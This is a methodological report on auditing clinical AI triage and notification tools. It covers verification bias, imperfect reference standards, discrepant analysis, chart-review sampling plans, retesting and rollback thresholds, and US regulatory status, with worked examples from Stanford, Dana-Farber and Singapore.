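Dana-Farber later used its software to email oncologists directly. The software read each new scan report, looked for patients whose cancer had progressed and who were likely to change treatment, and sent the oncologist a list of drug trials that matched the genetics of the patient's tumour. *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression* (Mazor, Farhat and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial of 20,707 patients.

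For about half of the patients in the notification group, a research assistant checked the chart first and could withhold the email. Every email included a short survey for the oncologist, and the researchers reviewed the cases where the oncologist disagreed. The trial therefore has two sets of objections to the software, one from the chart checks and one from the oncologists.

| | Check before sending | Survey after sending |
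|---|---|---|
| Who objected | Research assistant | Treating oncologist |
| Question | Does any reason on a fixed list rule the patient out? | Is it reasonable to consider new treatment? |
| Cases with an answer | 1,158 notices | 254 replies to 2,136 emails |
| Objections | 269 (23%) | 44 (17%) |
| Objections due to model error | 46 (17%) | 1 clear error (2%) |
| Most common reason | Uncontrolled brain metastases (96) | Mixed, unclear or slow progression (27) |

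Model error accounts for 17% of objections in the first review and 2% in the second. Part of the difference comes from how many other objections each review allowed. As a share of all cases with an answer, model errors make up 4.0% of the notices and 0.4% of the survey replies. That is still a tenfold difference, and several features of the two reviews could help explain it.

The research assistant and the oncologists answered different questions. The research assistant used a list of common reasons why patients can't join trials, such as brain metastases, poor general health or a lack of measurable disease, most of which the software wasn't designed to detect. An oncologist could answer Yes for a patient with brain metastases, because it may be reasonable to consider new treatment even if no trial would accept the patient. The research assistant also rejected 30 notices because the patient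 had already started a new treatment. Oncologists had a separate answer for this, so their 29 such replies did not count as disagreements.

The reviews may also have used different standards for an error. The researchers counted only one "clear" false positive among the oncologists' objections and attributed 27 others to mixed, unclear or slow progression. A stricter reviewer might say the software should not have flagged some of those patients. If all 27 counted as model errors, the share would rise from 2% to 64%.

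Another difference is that oncologists replied to only 12% of the emails. They may have deleted notices that were obviously wrong, which would leave clear errors out of the survey.

The research assistant had also checked some of the emails and removed errors before oncologists saw them. The 889 emails that passed this check made up about 42% of all those sent. Oncologists said the patient was likely to change treatment, or had already done so, in 81% of replies to checked emails and 84% of replies to unchecked ones. The check evidently made no large difference to their answers, but the survey was too small to detect a difference of a few percentage points.

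When the part of the software that predicts treatment changes crossed its threshold, a plan for new treatment followed within 30 days only 35% of the time. By that standard, about two-thirds of its predictions were wrong, although oncologists had agreed with 83% of the notices they answered. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a notice also required signs that the cancer had progressed. A flag can also be right about the patient's condition even if treatment doesn't change, because an oncologist can reasonably consider a new treatment and decide against it.

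## Estimating error rates from partly reviewed cases

Hospitalists at Stanford responded to 17% of the cases SCM Navigator triaged, and oncologists at Dana-Farber replied to 12% of the emails. An error rate calculated from these replies can be misleading because the cases that clinicians answer may differ from the rest, and some of the answers will be mistakes. If the hospital reviews only the disagreements, it also can't find the errors that the clinician and the tool share. The corrected figures below are the author's calculations, mostly from the counts that Wang and colleagues published, and are not findings of the Stanford study.

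### Weighting the answers to the full list of cases

Verification bias is the distortion of error rates that arises when clinicians check some kinds of case more often than others. Cronin and Vickers (2008) illustrate it in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* with an invented cancer screening programme for 500 people. Scans look abnormal in 100 people, of whom 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 people with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five.

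Among people who had a biopsy, the scan's sensitivity is 91% (50/55) and its specificity is 58% (35/60). But most people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, while few with normal scans did. Correcting for this lowers sensitivity to 57% and raises specificity to 91%, which means the scan misses many cancers but rarely flags people who don't have cancer.

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes the usual correction, which comes from Begg and Greenes. It takes the proportions with and without the condition among the checked cases and applies them to the unchecked cases with the same test result. At Stanford, hospitalists answered about a third of the flagged cases but only 13% of the Negative ones, so this correction applies.

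| Tool's label | All cases | Answered | Physician: Yes | Share Yes | Estimated Yes, all cases | Estimated No, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 1,429 | 435 | 272 | 62.5% | 894 | 535 |
| Maybe | 153 | 52 | 12 | 23.1% | 35 | 118 |
| Negative | 4,611 | 590 | 19 | 3.2% | 148 | 4,463 |
| Total | 6,193 | 1,077 | 303 | | 1,077 | 5,116 |

The estimated total of 1,077 wanted patients matches the number of answered cases only by coincidence. The four standard measures can be calculated from the last two columns.

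| Measure | Answered cases only | Weighted to all cases | Weighted calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.94 | 0.86 | (894 + 35) / 1,077 |
| Specificity | 0.74 | 0.87 | 4,463 / 5,116 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.58 | 0.59 | (894 + 35) / 1,582 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.97 | 0.97 | 4,463 / 4,611 |

Sensitivity falls because each of the 19 apparent false negatives now represents about eight patients, while each accepted Affirmative flag represents about three. The predictive values barely change because each is calculated among patients with the same flag result, and the correction mainly changes the balance between the two groups.

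Other studies show the same pattern. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of needle sampling for breast cancer, the correction lowered estimated sensitivity from 97% to 86%. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, simulated audits in which reviewers read every flagged chart but only a sample of the others. Ignoring the sampling led to sensitivity being overestimated by 0.13 on average and specificity being underestimated by 0.38.

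The corrected figures also need a margin for chance. Suppose a label has N cases, physicians answered n of them, and they said Yes to a share p. The estimated number of Yes cases is N × p, and Tang and colleagues give a formula for random samples that implies a standard error of

N × √[(1 − n/N) × p(1 − p) / (n − 1)]

The standard error is about 31 for the 148 missed patients and about 29 for the 929 correctly flagged patients, combining the two kinds of flag. A patient's odds of being flagged rather than missed are 929 to 148, and the log of these odds has a standard error of √[(29/929)² + (31/148)²], or 0.21. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back to a proportion gives a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of 0.80 to 0.90. The interval for specificity is 0.86 to 0.88.

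Sensitivity is less certain because it depends on only 19 answers. If the three probable misclicks were really No answers, it would rise from 0.86 to 0.88. The correction becomes unreliable when there are fewer apparent misses. In Cronin and Vickers' example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 people with normal scans raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They also discuss a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no missed cases. A single missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

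### When the answered cases are not typical

The correction assumes that, within each label, the chance of an answer doesn't depend on whether the hospitalist wanted the patient. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". It fails when clinicians use information missing from the data to decide whom to check (Arifin and Yusof, 2025, *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*).

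It could easily fail at Stanford. A hospitalist who disagrees with a Negative has a reason to record it, while one who agrees may move on to the next patient. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a similar problem with software that predicts acute heart disease from heart tracings. Clinicians choose whom to test partly from information the software doesn't have, so the tested patients can be at higher risk than untested patients with identical tracings. Similarly, a cardiologist's letter might prompt a hospitalist to answer Yes to a Negative case, which would make the estimate of 148 too high. But if hospitalists mostly answered the Negatives they could dismiss quickly and skipped the long charts, the estimate would be too low.

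Arifin and Yusof describe a method by the statistician Zhou for testing how much this matters. The auditor assumes how many times as likely an answer is for a wanted patient as for an unwanted one. The auditor then divides the odds that a patient is wanted among answered cases by this ratio to get the odds among all cases with the same label. For Negatives, the odds among answered cases are 19 to 571. If hospitalists were twice as likely to answer for a patient they wanted, the odds among all Negatives would be 9.5 to 571, which gives about 75 missed patients.

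| Assumption about who gets an answer | Missed patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted and unwanted patients equally likely | 148 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Negatives: wanted patients twice as likely | 75 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Negatives: wanted patients half as likely | 288 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Flags: wanted patients twice as likely | 148 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Flags: wanted patients half as likely | 148 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

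If both unfavourable assumptions for sensitivity held, sensitivity would be 0.70. The published data do not show which row is closest to the truth, so a hospital that uses this correction should also publish a range like this one.

Splitting the labels further can help. For example, if hospitalists answered Negatives from the scheduling screen at a different rate from those the LLM assessed, the auditor should weight the two kinds separately. However, each split leaves fewer answers per group, and splitting can't correct for anything the hospital didn't record. Reviewing a random sample of the unanswered cases is more reliable.

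### Scoring a tool against a clinician who misses patients

Weighting estimates how the hospitalists would have judged every patient, but their judgments may be wrong. Under the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), a reference standard must be the best available way to establish whether a condition is present, and it must not take into account the result of the test under evaluation. Stanford's hospitalists saw the tool's label before they answered, so their answers fail the requirement of independence from the test, however good they were.

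Before deployment, routine triage by Stanford's physicians had a sensitivity of only 0.55 but a specificity of 1.0 against the consensus labels, so they never selected an ineligible patient. Suppose a clinician with these error rates and a perfect tool both triage a list of 1,000 patients, 300 of whom are eligible.

| | Clinician: Yes | Clinician: No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags | 165 | 135 | 300 |
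| Tool does not flag | 0 | 700 | 700 |
| Total | 165 | 835 | 1,000 |

When scored against the clinician, the perfect tool has a positive predictive value of 165/300, or 0.55, and a specificity of 700/835, or 0.84. All 135 apparent false positives are patients the clinician missed. The predictive value equals the clinician's sensitivity, so it would be 0.55 on any list. The specificity depends on how many patients are eligible, and would be 0.95 if only 100 of the 1,000 were.

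SCM Navigator's positive predictive value of 0.58 is therefore no evidence by itself that many of its flags were wrong, or that they were right. Hospitalists who had seen the flags probably overlooked fewer patients than they did before deployment. The 0.55 may also understate their clinical skill, since some of the patients they passed over may have been going to intensive care or another unit the service doesn't cover.

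The same scoring can make a bad tool look good. A tool that flagged only the 165 patients the clinician chose would miss 135 eligible patients and still score 1.0 on every measure. Partial overlap between the tool's misses and the clinician's also inflates measured sensitivity. For example, a tool might flag 95% of the eligible patients the clinician finds but only 70% of those the clinician misses, perhaps because a short note makes both overlook the same conditions. Its measured sensitivity would be 0.95, but its true sensitivity would be (157 + 94) / 300, or 0.84.

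Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, found seven methods for correcting a tool's scores when the accuracy of the imperfect standard is known. A hospital could in principle use the 0.55 this way, but the simplest corrections assume that the tool and the clinician make mistakes independently, which is unlikely when the clinician has read the tool's answer. Latent class models instead estimate the accuracy of several imperfect tests at once, treating the correct answer as unknown. Models that make different assumptions about shared errors can fit the same data equally well but give different estimates, so the FDA recommends reporting results from several.

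Replacing the standard can change a study's conclusion. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 high-school students look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect AI. Measured against the public dataset's labels, the students' accuracy was 60.4% without AI help and 65.3% with it. The AI was trained on labels from the same dataset, so a student who copied one of its mistakes could be marked correct if the label contained the same mistake.

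A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the X-rays without seeing those labels, and judged 23 of the 50 indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy was 78.4% without AI help and 80.8% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The new grades aren't clearly better than the old labels, because the three readers' initial grades had a kappa of only 0.38 for whether disease was present. Also, 27 images are too few to rule out a real benefit from AI help.

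### Reviewing only the disagreements

The FDA advises against discrepant analysis, also called discrepant resolution, which laboratories have long used with new diagnostic tests. An auditor using this method would try to correct the reference standard by reviewing the cases where the tool and the clinician differ, changing the clinician's answer where the reviewer agrees with the tool, and recalculating the error rates. The FDA gives an example with 220 people. Each person has a new test and an older, imperfect one, and a reference standard shows who really has the condition.

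| Result | People | Have the condition | Do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Only the new test positive | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Only the older test positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Both tests negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The two tests gave different results for nine people, and the reference standard matched the new test's result for eight of them. Counting those eight as agreements raises agreement from 95.9% to 99.5% and gives the new test an apparent sensitivity of 45/46, or 98%. Its actual sensitivity was 86%, since it detected 44 of the 51 people with the condition. Both tests were wrong about seven of the 211 people on whom they agreed, and reviewing only the disagreements would miss those errors.

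The method is also biased in the tool's favor. A review can turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse, so the tool's score can only stay the same or rise. The FDA points out that even settling disagreements by coin toss would raise it. If Stanford had done this with its 222 disagreements, agreement would have risen from 79% to about 90%.

*Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay for the simultaneous detection of Mycoplasma pneumoniae* shows the effect in an evaluation of a test for two bacteria that cause pneumonia. After the laboratory retested only the samples with conflicting results, the test's estimated sensitivity for one of the bacteria rose from 91% to 100% and its estimated specificity from 96% to 100%.

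Among the answered cases at Stanford, the largest unreviewed group is the 571 patients whom neither the tool nor the hospitalist selected. The chart review suggested that 11 of the 19 apparent false negatives were real misses. Correcting only those 19 cases would raise sensitivity among the answered cases from 0.94 to 0.96. The next table adds errors among the 571 and assumes for simplicity that all 284 accepted flags were right and all 203 declined ones were wrong.

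| Agreed Negatives that were wrong | Patients missed by both | All missed patients | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 11 | 284 / 295 = 0.96 |
| 1% | 6 | 17 | 284 / 301 = 0.94 |
| 2% | 11 | 22 | 284 / 306 = 0.93 |
| 5% | 29 | 40 | 284 / 324 = 0.88 |
| 10% | 57 | 68 | 284 / 352 = 0.81 |

At 5%, the tool and the hospitalists would together have missed about 29 patients, more than the 19 apparent false negatives that the hospitalists recorded. That rate is hypothetical but plausible. If hospitalists noticed 55% of the patients the tool missed, as they did before deployment, then with 11 real catches, the tool would have missed 20 patients, nine of whom nobody noticed. If reading "Negative" on the screen halved that share, the tool would have missed 40 patients, 29 of them unnoticed, as in the 5% row.

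Reviewing disagreements is still the most efficient way to look for causes, because they contain far more errors per chart than agreements do. In *Automated Scoring of Chromogenic Media for Detection of Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus*, senior laboratory staff re-examined images of culture plates on which software and a technologist had disagreed. They attributed the disagreements to leftover sample material that had coloured the plate, borderline colours and colonies the technologist had missed. Each cause needs a different remedy, and the laboratory could identify them without an unbiased error rate.

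In *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, Esteban, Salar-Vidal and colleagues (2023) compared a rapid genetic test for joint infections with the laboratories' standard methods and found 79 apparent false positives. Further testing supported the new test in 76 of them. They reported this result separately and left the original sensitivity and specificity unchanged. The further tests mostly used the same genetic technique as the new test and may share some of its errors, which is another reason not to revise the original figures. An audit of a triage tool can likewise publish the original counts with the review's findings next to them.

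### Reporting percent agreement

When no reference standard exists, the FDA recommends calculating sensitivity and specificity as usual but calling them positive percent agreement and negative percent agreement, because they measure how often the test matches another fallible method. The advice is non-binding and addresses companies seeking approval for diagnostic tests, but it suits a hospital audit well. The evidence from Stanford supports saying that the tool flagged 94% of the patients whom hospitalists selected, but not that it detects 94% of eligible patients.

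The direction of the comparison has to be clear, because hospitalists selected only 58% of the patients the tool flagged. The FDA also discourages reporting overall agreement alone. In one of its examples, two tests each agree with the older method on 96.5% of people, but one has a positive percent agreement of 67.8% and the other 97.6%.

The guidance also warns against discarding uncertain results, which for SCM Navigator are the Maybe cases. One option it suggests is to calculate the figures twice, counting uncertain results first as positive and then as negative.

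| How Maybe counts | Positive percent agreement | Negative percent agreement |
|---|---|---|
| As a flag | 284 / 303 = 93.7% | 571 / 774 = 73.8% |
| As no flag | 272 / 303 = 89.8% | 611 / 774 = 78.9% |

The audit should publish these fractions with their confidence intervals, the full table of counts, and a description of how the clinicians decided, including whether they had seen the tool's output.

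### A sampling plan for all four cells

To estimate accuracy rather than agreement, a hospital has to review some cases from every cell of the table, including those where the clinician and the tool agreed. The FDA accepts a design that checks all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, provided that the check is a reference standard and the analysis accounts for the sampling. For a triage tool, the closest thing to a reference standard is the judgment of two clinicians who review the chart without seeing the tool's label or the first decision.

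The four cells at Stanford contain only the answered cases, so the plan below adds two groups for the rest. The case counts are real, but the review results are invented. Each reviewed chart's weight is the number of cases in its group divided by the number reviewed in that group.

| Group | Cases | Charts reviewed | Weight | Needed the service | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, accepted | 284 | 40 | 7.1 | 36 | 256 |
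| Flagged, declined | 203 | 60 | 3.4 | 18 | 61 |
| Flagged, no answer | 1,095 | 60 | 18.3 | 36 | 657 |
| Not flagged, wanted | 19 | 19 | 1.0 | 11 | 11 |
| Not flagged, agreed | 571 | 120 | 4.8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not flagged, no answer | 4,021 | 200 | 20.1 | 4 | 80 |

In this example, the tool correctly flagged about 974 patients and missed about 101, so its sensitivity is 974 / (974 + 101), or 0.91. Its specificity is 0.88. Simply pooling the reviewed charts would give a sensitivity of 90/107, or 0.84, because the sample includes every disputed Negative but only one in 20 unanswered Negatives.

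The standard error formula given earlier applies to each group, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 0.82 to 0.95. About 97% of the uncertainty comes from the patients the tool did not flag, and nearly all of that comes from those without an answer. Any extra review should therefore go to their charts. If reviewers read 400 of these charts instead of 200 and found eight misses instead of four, the interval would narrow to between 0.85 and 0.94.

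The plan covers 499 charts. Staff at Duke took an average of six minutes to complete a chart-based task with an LLM's help. At that rate, two reviewers who each read every chart would need about 100 hours in total, or four hours a week for six months. A hospital without that much reviewer time could report percent agreement and review only enough unflagged charts to estimate an upper limit on the miss rate.

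Even a well-designed sample gives only a rough estimate of sensitivity when misses are rare. Tang and colleagues tested their method on software at Duke that flags possible breast cancer recurrences, using patients whose charts reviewers had read in full. The software's true sensitivity for recurrences within three years was 0.63. In repeated samples of 125 unflagged charts, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.45 and 0.87.

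If a sample contains no misses, the formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero. Tang and colleagues instead find the largest number of missed patients that the whole group could plausibly contain when the sample has none. If reviewers checked 200 of the 4,021 unanswered Negatives and found no misses, the group could still contain as many as 71.

They also tried reviewing a pilot sample and then directing the remaining reviews towards patients the software had scored as higher risk, but this didn't consistently improve the estimates in the Duke data. SCM Navigator gives three labels rather than a risk score, so a simple random sample within each group is the sensible default.

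#### Checks by patient group

A tool with an overall sensitivity of 0.91 could have a much lower sensitivity for some groups of patients. The FDA recommends reporting results by site and by relevant clinical and demographic groups. For surgical triage, these might include surgical specialty, age, sex, race and preferred language. The length of the anaesthesia note is also worth including.

A sample large enough to estimate the overall miss rate may be too small to estimate the rate in a subgroup. If the 200 unanswered Negatives divide evenly among Stanford's three surgical specialties, each has about 67 charts. Finding no misses in 67 charts is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 4%, which is higher than the overall rate in the example. To learn about a small group, the auditor has to sample it more heavily and weight its charts separately. If reviewers read one in five charts of patients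 who need an interpreter and one in 20 of the others, each chart they read gets a weight of 5 in the first group and 20 in the second.

Percent agreement is a poor basis for comparing groups because it changes with the share of patients who have the condition. In the FDA's example of 220 people, 23% have the condition and positive percent agreement is 90.9%. With four times as many healthy people, positive percent agreement falls to 76.8%, even though both tests perform as before. A tool could therefore appear to work worse for younger patients only because fewer of them need the service. Clinicians may also overlook more eligible patients in one group than in another, which would make the tool's correct flags in that group look like false alarms.

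Comparing the blinded reviewers' verdicts across groups avoids both problems if the charts are equally complete. But with ten or more groups, at least one will probably stand out by chance. The auditor should choose the groups before seeing the results and check any striking difference in a fresh sample before changing the tool.

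## Correcting the cause and checking that the correction worked

Once reviewers have assigned causes, the hospital has to choose a fix for each one and name a person or group responsible for it.

| Cause | Usual repair | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Recording mistake | Change the form so that clinicians can see and correct their answers | EHR team |
| Event after the decision | Run the tool again when the plan changes, or accept the disagreement | Head of the service |
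| Process problem | Add an exclusion, or change the routine | Head of the service, with the EHR team |
| Model error | Change the prompt or the model | Developers |
| Missing or late input | Mend the data feed, or give the tool another document | Data team, with the department that writes the note |
| Criteria gap | Amend the written criteria, then the prompt | Clinical governance committee |
| Clinician oversight | Ask what the clinician saw, then change the screen or the training | Head of the service |
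| Practice variation | Agree on a rule, or accept the difference | Clinical governance committee |

Clinical governance is a hospital's system for setting and overseeing clinical policy. It belongs in the table because the criteria determine which patients get a service, and software developers shouldn't set them by editing a prompt.

Changing the model can do more harm than the error it was meant to fix. Before deployment, Wang and colleagues tested five OpenAI models in the same workflow. GPT-5 was the newest, but its accuracy of 0.94 was no better than o3-mini's 0.96. GPT-4o-mini had a sensitivity of only 0.23, compared with 0.91 for o3-mini. These models are old now, but a hospital that switches to a cheaper model could still lose most of its correct flags, even with the same prompt.

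Exclusion looks like the easiest repair at Stanford, but holding a flag until the patient reaches a ward the co-management team covers would be safer than excluding the patient permanently. Hospitalists declined 52 flags because the patient was going to an unsuitable level of care or belonged to a service the team doesn't work with. If the tool had labelled all 52 Negative, its positive predictive value would have risen from 0.58 to 284/435, or 0.65, and its specificity from 0.74 to 0.80. But one patient in the chart review went to intensive care after surgery and later moved to an ordinary ward, where the team saw them. The early flag was harmless, whereas a permanent exclusion would have made the tool miss this patient.

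Stanford's hospitalists had already received online modules, handouts and demonstrations from colleagues. Before ordering another course to correct clinicians' oversights, the head of the service should find out whether the hospitalists are reading the tool's explanations.

### Who decides when physicians disagree about the criteria

Rereading a chart can't settle whether a patient needed a hospitalist. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, discuss the same problem in testing AI judges, models that grade the output of other AI systems. The paper recommends keeping both answers when clinicians differ for good reasons.

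In an audit of 124 urology consultations, three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts but showed only slight to fair agreement about which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. The auditor's accuracy therefore depended on whose opinion counted as correct. SCM Navigator has the same problem with mild hypertension. One hospitalist could rate most of its flags correct while another could rate them wrong, and no change to the software would satisfy both.

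A workable arrangement is for the head of the co-management service to bring a set of disputed charts to a small group of hospitalists, surgeons and anaesthetists, who each judge the charts alone before discussing them. Developers attend to explain what the tool can detect, but don't vote. If the group can't agree, the head of the service proposes a rule and the governance committee approves or rejects it, because they are accountable for the patients who don't get seen.

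The group should first ask why the hospitalists differ. Besides staffing, Wang and colleagues suggest as possible reasons years of experience and how well each hospitalist knows the patients of a particular surgical service. If hospitalists decline patients mainly on busy days, narrower clinical criteria would only hide a staffing problem.

Sometimes it is best to accept the variation. The tool can then label such patients "Maybe", which leaves the choice to the hospitalist. The audit should calculate the tool's accuracy under both defensible rules to show whether the dispute affects the audit's conclusions.

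### Stanford's pilot and later results

SCM Navigator's specificity appears to have improved after its first months. An early report on the pilot gives 0.41, while Wang and colleagues report 0.74.

| | Pilot report | Later report |
|---|---|---|
| Cases triaged | 2,453 | 6,193 |
| Cases flagged | 1,280 (52%) | 1,582 (26%) |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Specificity | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Apparent false positives reviewed or coded | 136 | 203 |
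| Documents the LLM read | Anaesthesia note | Anaesthesia note and medication list |
| Accuracy on past cases | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The pilot team traced 83 of the 136 false positives (61%) to upstream data. For example, the tool had flagged patients scheduled for outpatient procedures, who should never have been on the list. Another 17 came from differences of opinion between physicians.

The later report describes three exclusions based on structured data. The tool labels a case Negative if the schedule shows an outpatient procedure with no planned overnight stay, if the operation will take place outside the main hospital, or if an outside physician group manages the patient.

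These exclusions could account for the whole improvement. If the 136 cases were all the apparent false positives in the pilot, a specificity of 0.41 means hospitalists agreed with about 96 Negative labels. Changing the 83 upstream errors to Negatives would raise specificity to (96 + 83) / (96 + 136), or 0.77, slightly better than the later result.

However, neither report documents when Stanford added the exclusions or whether it rescored old cases afterward, so the comparison is not a clean before-and-after test. Other things may also have changed, since the two reports describe different input documents and different accuracy on past cases.

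The counts are also hard to reconcile. Both counts start on 22 September 2025, so the later total should include the pilot's cases. If those cases kept their original labels, the tool flagged only 302 of the other 3,740, or 8%, after flagging 52% in the pilot. The later report also lists 73 flags that hospitalists declined for operational reasons, fewer than the 83 upstream errors in the pilot alone. Stanford may have rescored, recoded or dropped some of the early cases. Or the flag rate may have fallen that far, and the missing upstream errors may be among the 54 declined flags with no itemised reason.

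If Stanford kept the old scheduling data, it could settle the question with fairly little work. It would apply the exclusions to all 2,453 pilot cases, using the schedule as it stood the day before surgery, and count how many of the 83 wrong flags are removed and how many patients whom hospitalists wanted are also removed.

### A measured repair in Singapore

At National University Hospital in Singapore, radiographers must know whether a patient has an implant, such as a pacemaker, before an MRI scan. They used to search every patient's records two days beforehand, which took about 400 minutes a day. *Data Analytics Dashboard for Pre–Magnetic Resonance Imaging Safety Screening* (Teo, Jen and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard that searches the records each night for device-related keywords and flags the matches. The dashboard uses fixed rules rather than AI, but a person checks each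 flag, as with a triage tool.

In June 2024 the hospital refined the keywords, especially those for shunts, which drain fluid from the brain. Teo and colleagues compared a three-month period before the change with one after it. The counts below are the whole numbers that fit their published percentages.

| | February to April 2024 | August to October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 50 | 66 |
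| Wrong flags | 129 | 11 |
| Missed devices | 4 | 7 |
| Positive predictive value | 27.9% | 85.7% |
| Sensitivity | 92.6% | 90.4% |
| Specificity | 98.3% | 99.9% |

The fall in wrong flags is far too large to be chance, but the effect on missed devices is much less certain. Teo and colleagues report that the fall in sensitivity was not statistically significant (P = 0.66). With so few devices, though, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 8, so a hospital can't rule out that the repair caused more devices to be missed.

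The two periods also covered different patients. Running the old and new keyword lists on the same visits would have shown exactly which flags the change removed, because a keyword search always returns the same results for the same text.

Teo and colleagues kept recording misses for another year, which showed what to repair next. Of 22 missed devices, 15 were due to timing, such as appointments made after the nightly update, six to gaps in the data, and one to a missing keyword, which the hospital has since added. More work on keywords would therefore prevent very few misses.

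Better flags didn't immediately lead to fewer cancelled scans. Staff cancelled 13 scans on arrival in the main study year, about the same as before the dashboard. The number fell to eight the next year, but the hospital was also running awareness campaigns. The sensitivity figures also leave out many devices, because same-day appointments and paper records bypassed the dashboard. It assessed only 238 of the 451 devices that patients had. Radiographers still interview every patient before the scan, and Teo and colleagues report no harm from the misses.

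### Retesting after every change

To separate the effect of a repair from a change in patients, a hospital needs a fixed set of cases that it can run through both the old and new versions. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose most of the elements of such a test for AI systems in general. For a triage tool, they can be combined with the chart review as follows:

1. Freeze a set of past cases with the notes, medication list and schedule as they stood at the information cut-off. Include disagreements and a random sample of agreements, each with a label from blinded reviewers.
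2. Divide the cases into a working set, which the developers may study, and a sealed set, which they may not.
3. Write down how many new errors of each kind the hospital will tolerate.
4. Run both versions on both sets, several times if the answers vary.
5. Run the new version silently on fresh cases, and have reviewers judge those where the versions differ without knowing which version gave which label.
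6. Release the new version with a written threshold for going back to the old one.

Developers can use the working set to catch old faults that return, and the sealed set to check whether a repair works on cases they didn't tune it for. Stanford could start with its 222 disagreements and about 200 agreements, including patients whom neither the tool nor the hospitalist selected. Once developers use results from the sealed set to guide revisions, that set is no longer an independent test. The hospital should then move those cases to the working set and seal new ones.

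The two kinds of error need separate limits. Suppose a new prompt changes the results on 400 frozen cases like this:

| | Wrong flags | Missed patients |
|---|---|---|
| Old errors corrected | 27 | 3 |
| New errors introduced | 3 | 9 |
| Net change | 24 fewer | 6 more |

The new prompt gets 18 more cases right, raising accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, but it misses six more patients. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would release the new prompt. Real prompt changes can involve similar trade-offs. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which a prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points, as scored by an AI judge, but also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

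Using an AI judge to choose between prompts is risky because the winning prompt may be the one whose errors the judge misses. Across eight designs, AI judges did little better than chance at telling a complete clinical note from the same note with a fact removed. Blinded clinicians should therefore decide the final comparison, even if an LLM has narrowed the options.

Fresh cases matter because a frozen set can't include new kinds of patient or new note templates. SCM Navigator triages more than 1,000 cases a month, so two weeks of silent running would supply about 500. Reviewers would read every case on which the versions differ and a sample of those that both versions label Negative.

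The hospital should repeat the test after any change to the model, prompt, criteria or data feeds. This includes vendor updates, which can change a model's behaviour without changing the product's name.

#### When to go back to the old version

The hospital should choose a numerical rollback threshold before release. Suppose reviewers read 100 random Negative charts a month and normally find that 2% are missed patients. If the threshold is six missed patients in a month, chance alone would trigger a rollback in only 1.5% of months if the miss rate stayed at 2%. If the miss rate rose to 8%, a month's review would trigger a rollback 82% of the time.

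The rule would detect a smaller rise, to 4%, in only 21% of months. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest cumulative-sum charts for monitoring. These add up small departures from the expected rate month by month, so a modest but lasting rise eventually crosses the limit. One serious injury, or the return of a fault that the hospital had already corrected, should prompt a review even if the chart has not crossed its limit.

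The hospital can return to the old version of the tool only if that version still works. It should save the old prompt, criteria and settings, and check that the vendor still offers the old model. If the vendor doesn't, the fallback is manual triage, and the service needs enough staff to do it.

#### When second reads may stop

Second reads of every unflagged case, like those dermatologists did for DERM, can stop once a random sample supports the miss rate the hospital has agreed to accept. For a standard of 99% correct negatives, the sample needs 299 charts with no misses. The sample should come from cases triaged by the version of the tool now in use. Afterwards, the hospital should keep reading a smaller random sample.

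SCM Navigator would not meet a 99% standard on its published results, because 1.9% of the answered Negatives were missed patients. If amended criteria caught the seven patients missed because of criteria gaps, the rate would fall to 0.7%, though the hospital would need a new sample to confirm this.

Every substantial change restarts the count, which is a good reason to group small repairs into one release. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to correct medical AI that has got worse, describes a trade-off in which too much retraining can make a model unstable, while too little lets its performance decay.

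### Legal duties in December 2026

The companies that make clinical AI have most of the legal duties to monitor it. A hospital that buys a tool has to find out what its supplier must do, and a hospital that builds its own has to check whether it counts as a manufacturer itself.

#### United States

The duties depend partly on whether the software is a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some decision support software from the definition of a device. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), software must meet conditions that include not analysing medical images. Software that reads skin photographs therefore can't qualify, but software that reads only notes might.

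The urgency of a decision may also affect whether a triage tool counts as a device. According to The National Law Review, the FDA removed most of the wording that automatically classed software for time-critical decisions as a device, but left it in at least one place. The regulatory status of a tool for emergency departments is therefore less clear than that of one that runs the day before surgery.

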